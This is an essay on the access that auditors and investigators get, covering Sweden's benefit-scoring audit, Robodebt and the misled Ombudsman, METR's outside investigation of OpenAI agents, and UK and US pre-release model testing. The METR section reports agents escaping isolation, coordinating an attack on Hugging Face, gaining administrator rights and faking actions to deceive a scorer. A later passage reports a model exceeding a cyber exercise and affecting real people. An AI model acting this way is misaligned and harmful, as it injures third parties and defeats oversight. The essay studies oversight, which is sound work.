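The system stayed in use for years after ISF's finding. Sweden's data protection authority, which can impose fines, opened an inspection in June 2025, after the journalists had published. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency took the system out of use during the inspection, and the authority closed the case that November. The agency gave a different reason, saying that it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law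 and that it now received data on absences from employers. The timing still suggests that ISF lacked authority more than information, since it had the evidence in 2018 and the agency was free to disagree.

Relations between the two agencies have been quieter since. ISF began a new study of automation and AI in social insurance in 2024. Försäkringskassan's formal reply to the finished report, *Svar på ISF-rapport* (2026), consists largely of a statement that it has no comments.

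### Information that agencies are unsure they may collect

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) found a further reason for gaps in the record. It examines whether seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, the police and the tax agency, work effectively to prevent ethnic discrimination in their decisions, and does not focus on AI. The auditors concluded that the agencies rarely analyse the risks in their own operations and so cannot judge whether their precautions are enough. The agencies were also unsure how to look for discrimination without breaking the rules on personal data.

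Testing a scoring program for ethnic bias requires some information about ethnicity or origin, and an agency that fears breaking the law by gathering such information will have none to hand over. A stronger right of access would not remove that fear. The auditors recommended that the government have a suitable agency teach the others which methods they can use. ISF's study suggests that the difficulty is not always real, since its dataset from one of the same seven agencies included country of birth and foreign background.

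### Would a stronger right have helped?

| Audit | What the auditor had | Main obstacle | Would a stronger right of access have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, LASER and PredPol | Every program database, interviews in eight police areas | Information never collected or not kept | No |
| Los Angeles, ELUCD | One sample report | Information held by a company | Only if the right covered firms without a city contract |
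| New York, POST Act | Published policies | No separate policies for tools that police called "enhancements" | No |
| Netherlands, nine algorithms | Enough to pass or fail each system | At first, no standard to judge by | No |
| Sweden, benefit model | Outcomes of 6,129 investigations | Agency rejected the finding | No for the inspectorate, yes for the journalists |

The table shows only one outright refusal, which affected the journalists. This fits the idea that a legal right of access works, because agencies that must open their files generally do. New York's state comptroller had a similar experience, and its staff also had to work with incomplete records of the city's AI tools.

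Auditors' accounts of their own limits deserve a good deal of trust, because auditors have to defend their findings to the agency they criticise and readers can check their arithmetic. The Los Angeles auditors, for example, printed the conflicting patrol figures side by side and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the fall in crime. They had little reason to exaggerate the gaps, because the gaps weakened their own report.

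Auditors' choice of subjects is a bigger problem for generalising from audits. Auditors have limited time and tend to pick work they expect to finish, so the systems hardest to examine may never appear in their reports. The full Swedish version of the 2026 audit, Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), says the auditors considered only ethnicity to keep the work feasible. They did not examine individual cases or try to establish whether discrimination had occurred. In Los Angeles, the auditors dropped ELUCD once they learned they could not get its data. Completed audits will therefore make access look like less of an obstacle than it is.

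Auditors also cannot choose to examine a system they don't know exists. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that a later audit by the Dutch national audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. Only 5 percent of them appeared in the official register of algorithms, and agencies had not properly assessed the dangers of around half.

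## Investigations after harm

An agency whose program has hurt people has strong reasons not to answer investigators truthfully. In 2017 an Australian ombudsman investigating a welfare program relied on requests, and officials misled his office. A royal commission, a temporary inquiry with legal power to demand documents and testimony, began investigating the same program in 2022 and uncovered what officials had held back. In 2026 three outside researchers examined a serious incident at OpenAI without any such power. They still learned a great deal, partly because they could check much of what the company gave them.

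### How averaged income became a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A second department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy behind it. The size of a benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme started from the tax office's figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, sets out the steps. The program first spread the year's income evenly:

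averaged fortnightly income = income for the year ÷ 26

It then compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that the report had been right. Anyone who could not do so received a demand for repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. She claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, which is simpler than the real rule. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and credits her with A$1,000 in every fortnight. For each fortnight on benefits it calculates an overpayment of

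0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

The method does no harm to someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some of them had to find pay slips several years old. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019.

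The calculation was a simple division, so nobody needed to see inside a complex model to spot the fault. It was harder to establish whether the law let the department treat an average as proof of a debt. Some of the best evidence on that was in the departments' own legal advice.

### What the Ombudsman asked for and got

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in January 2017 after receiving many complaints. Social Services already had legal advice from 2014 that using averaged income to calculate benefits might not be consistent with the law. Its staff circulated the advice among themselves on 15 January, the day before a first meeting with the Ombudsman's office. The royal commission later found that the senior officials at the meeting did not mention the advice.

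Social Services then asked its lawyers a narrower question, whether averaging was lawful as a last resort when no better information was available. On 24 January a lawyer answered yes, "on a general basis" and without details of the information involved. The royal commission found that this advice was incorrect and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

| What the Ombudsman's office requested in 2017 | What the department sent |
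|---|---|
| From Human Services, January: legal advice on the scheme | 24 January: advice on the online process, but not on the method of calculating income |
| From Social Services, 19 February: the authority for averaging, and any legal advice on it, past or present | 23 February: the new advice only |
| From Social Services, 24 February: its advice that the law would have to change, with related notes and emails | 1 March: the 2014 and 2017 advice with a written explanation, but not the instructions behind the 2014 advice |

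The Ombudsman's staff noticed that the advice from Human Services assumed a person made each decision and did not address full automation. Their request of 24 February quoted a 2015 briefing in which Human Services had told ministers that, according to Social Services, the scheme would need new legislation. Human Services had handed over that briefing in January, so the investigators could tell from it that Social Services had more material to provide.

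Emails that the National Anti-Corruption Commission published show how Social Services came to leave the 2014 advice out of its reply in February. A department lawyer found the advice and said the Ombudsman's request covered it. A policy official disagreed, arguing that the Ombudsman wanted only advice on averaging as a last resort. The lawyer's manager agreed with her, and the official drafted a reply with both pieces of advice attached. But that afternoon Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, approved a reply that contained only the new advice.

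The lawyer had also pointed out that the request was informal. She wrote that if the Ombudsman issued a formal notice, there would be "only very limited bases upon which information can be withheld".

In its explanation of 1 March, Social Services told the Ombudsman that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns, so new legislation was no longer necessary. This account rested largely on the memory of an official who had changed jobs and thrown away his notebooks. An early draft described it as "unclear" whether Human Services had changed the plan or Social Services had misunderstood it. A senior official replied that she thought Human Services had adjusted the process and her own department had come to understand it better, and the final version omitted the uncertainty.

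In January 2017 the Department of Human Services (DHS) paused the scheme to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman reported that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time" of the decision. The department then resumed the scheme.

### What compulsory powers uncovered

The scheme ended before anyone compelled this evidence. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Two months later, in a case brought by a woman named Amato, the Federal Court made orders that the parties had agreed to. The court declared that averaged tax data could not establish that she owed a debt, according to official text reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021). The royal commission followed in August 2022, after a change of government.

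The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It found that Human Services and Social Services had both given the Ombudsman incomplete answers and withheld key documents. It also found three false claims in the explanation of 1 March: that Human Services had revised its use of averaging, that Social Services had therefore dropped its objection, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The lawyer's 2014 instructions would have shown that the third claim was false, and the commission concluded that officials had deliberately withheld them.

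The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated the same events with its own compulsory powers. It held private hearings on 35 days, but the further documents it demanded from the two departments were largely duplicates of ones it already had. In March 2026 it agreed with the royal commission that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared a second Social Services official of corrupt conduct, although the royal commission had found that she too had knowingly misled him. The documents showed what the officials wrote, but both inquiries still had to judge what each official believed.

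Investigators with compulsory powers also could not obtain a record that may never have existed. The royal commission found that the head of Human Services had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a written report on the scheme. When the anti-corruption commission demanded any record of such an instruction, PwC produced eight documents, none of which mentioned one. The anti-corruption commission did not find that the department head had engaged in corrupt conduct.

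### Whether the missing papers would have mattered

According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman who had handled the requests, first saw 2014 emails about robodebt's legal problems at the royal commission hearing. She told the commission that, with that advice, the Ombudsman would have publicly called for the government to scrap the scheme.

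Her evidence deserves weight, but it was a judgment, made six years later, about what her own office would have done. The office also had the 2014 legal advice by 1 March, more than five weeks before it reported. It still lacked the instructions and internal emails that contradicted the department's explanation.

Terry Carney, a professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, reached the right answer with much less information. On 8 March 2017, he ruled on a debt that rested on averaged income. He held that averaging could not prove a debt and could at best raise enough doubt to justify further enquiries, because the evidence was weak and because of "simple mathematics". A Human Services lawyer recommended accepting the ruling and saw no important legal principle in it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a system for publishing significant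 first-level rulings on social security, which would make it easier for an ombudsman to find future rulings like Carney's.

The Ombudsman's office had also drafted a passage on whether the scheme was legal, but left it out of its report. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the royal commission's finding that the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, took none of the possible steps to get the question resolved. The commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's supporters deflect criticism. The commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), names three other checks that failed to hinder the scheme: the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work. One department's missing emails therefore don't fully explain why oversight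 failed.

Glenn's office did not use its strongest power either. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* notes that the Ombudsman could have required documents and answers by formal notice, with penalties for refusal, but only made requests. Judging by what the department's lawyer wrote, a notice would probably have produced the 2014 advice sooner. It might not have corrected the explanation of 1 March, since officials can also misstate events in reply to a notice. To catch a misstatement, the investigators needed other records to compare with the explanation, such as the ministerial briefing that had helped them catch the earlier omission.

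Lack of access to information was probably the binding constraint in February 2017. By April the office knew enough to say publicly that the scheme's legal basis was in doubt, and its unwillingness to say so now limited it at least as much as lack of access did.

### Letting investigators look for themselves

The royal commission recommended that agency heads and their staff be legally required to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. It also recommended giving the Ombudsman a power like that of the Auditor-General, whose staff can go directly into agencies' computer systems. A 2024 bill contained both changes. It allowed the Ombudsman's officers to search and copy electronic records, including remotely, and made it an offence to deny them reasonable assistance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on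 how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

Direct access addresses the problem in Robodebt better than a duty alone, because an investigator who can search a department's email does not depend on which attachments an official chooses to send. Agencies may still influence what the investigator can search. The bill's explanatory notes anticipated that agencies would partition their systems so that the Ombudsman saw only relevant material. Iain Anderson, the current Ombudsman, told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that his office, not the agency, had to decide what was relevant.

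These powers work only if someone is willing to use them. Civil Liberties Australia, an advocacy group, objected that the bill did not guarantee that the Ombudsman would be "a tough, external arbiter of truth and honesty". Anderson promised to use all his powers where necessary, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The royal commission also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, including their technical aspects and fairness.

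In the Netherlands, a regulator with compulsory powers examined a comparable scandal while it was still unfolding. Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the tax administration had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in a program that scored them for risk. The administration had also kept unneeded records of dual nationality for about 1.4 million people. The authority later imposed a €2.75 million fine. Its findings were about the data the administration's systems stored and used, whereas the Australian dispute was about what officials had known and intended.

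### An investigation on the company's terms

In July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms:

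- three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation;
- six days at OpenAI's offices, after an original plan of two;
- seven questions agreed in advance, one of them added by OpenAI;
- events between 26 June and 13 July only;
- no queries to the main model involved;
- no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, though the researchers could request it;
- a right for OpenAI to redact any non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the work.

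The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another.

They also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier proposed this as a central question for such investigations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could no longer use the model either.

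METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Even on these terms, the researchers learned a good deal. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given a hacking task that was impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn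 how the scorer worked. The outside investigation thus improved on the early public explanation, since The Decoder, summarizing OpenAI's first account, had reported that the motive was to steal solutions.

METR could also test whether its evidence was complete. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI eventually provided a broader set of 1,196 that partly overlapped with the first. METR then sampled 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. The Ombudsman had no comparable way to measure what Social Services had left out.

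The check was limited because both sets of records came from OpenAI. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. Agents had also faked actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, in small tests of a technique for deceiving the scorer. They had gained administrator rights over the system behind the message board before OpenAI copied its contents. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

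Fuller access worsened the researchers' shortage of time. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have caught a lie.

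On the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers disagreed about how much independence such terms allow. One argued that METR's access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice when their first access was insufficient. METR acknowledged that its staff worried a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

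The practical alternative to METR's investigation may have been no outside investigation at the time. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe it as the only external investigation of the breach and note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting. Lawsuits, official inquiries and METR's standing access at OpenAI and Anthropic came later.

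### What hindsight hides

All of these investigations followed a public failure, so they cannot show how often officials or companies mislead their overseers. A royal commission has nothing to investigate when a department answers an ombudsman fully, or when its deception goes undetected. Christopher Jessup, Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that he received "a very high level of cooperation" from the heads of intelligence agencies. They were legally required to help with his inspections, but his experience suggests that the conduct in Robodebt was not universal.

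Hindsight also makes the missing papers look easier to find. By 2022 the royal commission knew that averaging was unlawful and could investigate who had known this and when. In 2017 the Ombudsman's staff had about three months, and a senior official had given them a plausible explanation that they had no specific reason to disbelieve.

Earlier warning signs may get no outside scrutiny if they harm no one outside the company. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR's terms did not cover that activity or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

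## What the UK AI Security Institute has been given by agreement

METR could examine OpenAI's agents only because the company invited it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a government department, yet it also tests models by invitation. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models before release, in some cases with safeguards switched off. It has learned things that users of the public products could not have learned. In September 2026 it lost some of that access, apparently because the American government intervened.

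### From Bletchley to the first unreleased models

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in November 2023. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park that month, governments and leading developers agreed to cooperate on testing new models, including before release. Companies that did not cooperate faced no penalty. In April 2024 Politico reported that few developers had yet given the institute a model before release.

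The institute's own publications from that spring are consistent with this. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers and announced the institute's first test results, from an April exercise on publicly available models. The institute therefore had staff and working tests before it had many unreleased models to test. Access was probably its binding constraint at that stage, because more researchers testing public models could not have warned anyone before a launch.

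Anthropic then let the institute test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released in June 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that this access was probably as shallow as it could be, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and because Anthropic described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. This argument rests on what Anthropic left unsaid, so it is only a guess. Testers with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability that users later find with more time and newer methods.

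By the end of its first year the institute had carried out several tests before release. In UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it named tight timelines as a key challenge and described three tiers of testing that it was piloting:

- light: automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting;
- standard: some manual work, such as devising new attacks on the model, which takes one to two weeks;
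- elevated: extended probing by specialists, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps a human with a harmful task, which can take several weeks.

The institute planned to move to a higher tier of testing when quick tests turned up something worrying. This is largely impossible when a developer hands over a model only a week before launch. The institute also thought the science was too young for any test to certify a model as safe, and said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim that its tests showed the most a model could do for a determined attacker.

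### The joint tests of late 2024

The institute examined two more models that year with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. They were an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both describe the work as joint.

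For Sonnet, at least, the two institutes worked more separately than the word "joint" suggests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the British institute's description, "separate but complementary tests", and lists biology, hacking, software and safety as the areas covered. The o1 report also presents each institute's methods and results for software development in separate sections. Two teams with their own methods can check each other's work, but only where both test the same ability and both publish.

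These tests showed that two leading developers would hand over models before launch, but they were less useful to the public at launch. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on Sonnet four weeks after the model's release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's own safety report, noted that the institutes had tested o1 but omitted the results. Anyone deciding on launch day whether to rely on o1 had only OpenAI's findings and those of testers it had chosen to include.

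In their separate report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said they had tested "a version of" the model. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so results for the tested version may not hold exactly for the released one.

### Safeguards and reasoning in 2025

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of how they worked with the British and American testers. UK AISI said in a companion post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that both companies had given it in-depth access, including "non-public tooling and safeguard details".

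Those details matter because a chatbot's safeguards usually have several parts. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs may screen its inputs and outputs. A tester with only the public product may not know which part produced a refusal, while one who knows the design can attack each part in turn and tell the company which one failed.

Blockchain News, summarising Anthropic's account, reported that the two governments' teams had access to systems at several stages of development. They tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs meant to catch attempts to get round a model's rules. Repeated tests let a company fix weaknesses between rounds, and the institute described the work as finding and remedying vulnerabilities. This is some of the better evidence that the institute's access changed a product, although it comes entirely from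 the parties to the arrangement.

Access still differed between companies. Later in 2025 the institute studied whether models working as coding assistants would sabotage AI safety research. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5.

A model's reasoning can show that it suspects a test, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence. The institute partly addressed this by building test sessions that closely resembled its own staff's everyday use of a coding assistant. When the researchers asked the models to tell tests from real use, all four did little better than chance. Skilled test design thus made up for some of the missing access, though the researchers still had less information to explain any odd behaviour by GPT-5.

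### Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra

The institute has built simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. A body that works with several developers can compare their unreleased models, while each company can normally see only its own.

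The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for the models to find.

OpenAI gave the institute access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, from 10 to 13 November 2026. The institute also tested two older OpenAI models without those safeguards. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports which models solved Zero Energy, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs.

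| Model | Runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

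The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The main differences, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), were that the network was smaller than a typical company's and no security team was on duty to respond. A configuration error also let the models reach internal resources that the institute had meant to block, although it did not give them any login details.

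This result depended on both access and preparation. If the safeguards had been on, the institute might have measured only how often the model refused to hack. The institute also needed a range ready in advance, because four days would have been far too short to build one. Running the model was cheap, at roughly $2,000 for 12 runs at the median cost, so the scarce inputs were the unreleased model and the people who had spent months preparing to test it.

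The test's effects are less clear. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after testing ended, and at launch gave the model its own "Critical" rating for hacking ability. The institute published its results two weeks later and said they supported that rating. OpenAI may have seen the results before launch, but the published accounts do not show that they affected its decision. The National Cyber Security Centre did respond to the results by telling organisations to reassess their defences.

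Switching safeguards off also brings risks. In August 2026 the institute reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5 that it had deliberately run with internet access, as was its practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests, and Zero Energy had no internet connection.

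### What the published tests leave out

The institute's reports describe tests that went ahead. If a company withheld a model, or supplied it too late for serious work, there may be no report. A list of published tests therefore makes voluntary access look more reliable than it is, just as a list of completed audits makes a legal right of access look more reliable than it is. Outsiders cannot calculate how often companies agree, because the institute does not publish a full list of its requests.

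Most of the agreements are secret. Outsiders generally can't tell how much notice a company must give, whether the institute may ask for a model's weights, or whether the company can object to a sentence in a report. Without knowing those terms, they can't tell whether a test was narrow because the company refused to allow more or because the institute wanted no more. The public learned of the clearest gap in the record from a newspaper.

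### The dispute over who tests first

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the UK institute, although similar American organisations had received access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

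The American government had already intervened in June, when it temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

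On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Its stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

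Much of this comes from unnamed sources. A senior administration official gave Politico the reason for the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. The case of Mythos 5.1 is well supported by Anthropic's announcement and by De Zoete's on-the-record acknowledgement that the institute lacked access to the model. The evidence on the models launched on 22 September is weaker. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test them, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

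The administration official also said that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But Jones reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Either American testers had already finished with Astra, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the newspaper credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and said the institute would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), reported that the president's representatives,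 OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

Accounts also differ on how firm the original instruction was. Butcher describes it as an order, while Stan and Reuters describe it as a request. Anthropic would have been free to refuse a request, though that might have been hard a few months after the June ban.

The Zero Energy test is better evidence of the reversal than any of the October reports, because OpenAI gave the institute an unreleased model within a month and the institute said so publicly. The test does not show that the institute also regained access to Anthropic's unreleased models. In December the institute said only that it expected to test models from other laboratories.

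The lost weeks may have done little direct harm in Britain, because Mythos 5.1 was not available there. But part of the institute's job is to warn the government about what new models can do, and foreign attackers could eventually use such abilities against British targets.

### Whether a law would serve better

The institute's publications contain much of the government's case for keeping access voluntary. The institute presents itself as a constructive partner that finds weaknesses for companies to fix, which gives companies a reason to share more than the minimum. A company answering a legal demand may hand over only what it names, and outside testers often don't know which internal tool or safeguard document to ask for. *Signals in the Noise* also attributes the institute's unusually deep access to trust.

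Agreement also let the institute start testing unreleased models within a year of its founding, without waiting for Parliament to legislate. Because its methods change quickly, lawmakers would struggle to define the right level of access in advance. The European Union's code of practice, for example, specifies only "appropriate" access.

However, this access is voluntary, so a company can withdraw it, and a third party can interrupt it, as happened in September. The partnership may also affect the institute's independence. The institute lists freedom from conflicts of interest among the main benefits of outside testing, yet it needs the goodwill of the companies it judges. Its staff, like METR's, have reason to worry about how companies will react to a critical report. Still, the institute did publish the Mythos 5 incident, which reflected badly on both Anthropic's model and the institute's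 own test.

As of early December 2026, no British law required developers to submit models for testing before release. Narayan was due to say in a speech on 12 October that AI laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves. According to Butcher, he planned to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. These amendments would not give the institute a right of access to models.

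A separate bill, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors. It is a private member's bill, few of which become law without government support. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has pledged to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common international standards. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill.

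A British law could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company that wanted British customers could then no longer choose to withdraw from testing. The law would have helped less in September, when the obstacle was another government. If Washington had banned Anthropic from sharing Mythos 5.1 abroad, the company could have obeyed both governments by not offering the model in Britain, and the institute would still have had nothing to test.

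## What the US government's AI testing centre has been given by agreement

The American counterpart of UK AISI is a small centre in the Commerce Department, and it too depends on developers' consent. By May 2026 five developers had agreed to let it test models before release. In June the White House put other agencies in charge of testing models for hacking ability and, according to press reports, told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Outsiders now know very little about what the centre's access achieves.

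### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under each agreement it would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within months.

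When the Trump administration renamed the centre in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the centre's work stayed largely the same, and it continued to test models for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the government told the centre to lead assessments of models that bear on national security.

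On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions. Meta was not among the five developers with agreements, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public description of what the agreements provide:

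- evaluation of models before release, and further assessment afterwards;
- models with reduced or removed safeguards, which developers supply "frequently";
- testing in classified environments;
- a role for evaluators from other agencies, who give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

This is substantial access. A classified setting, for example, should let government specialists check a model's answers against secret knowledge.

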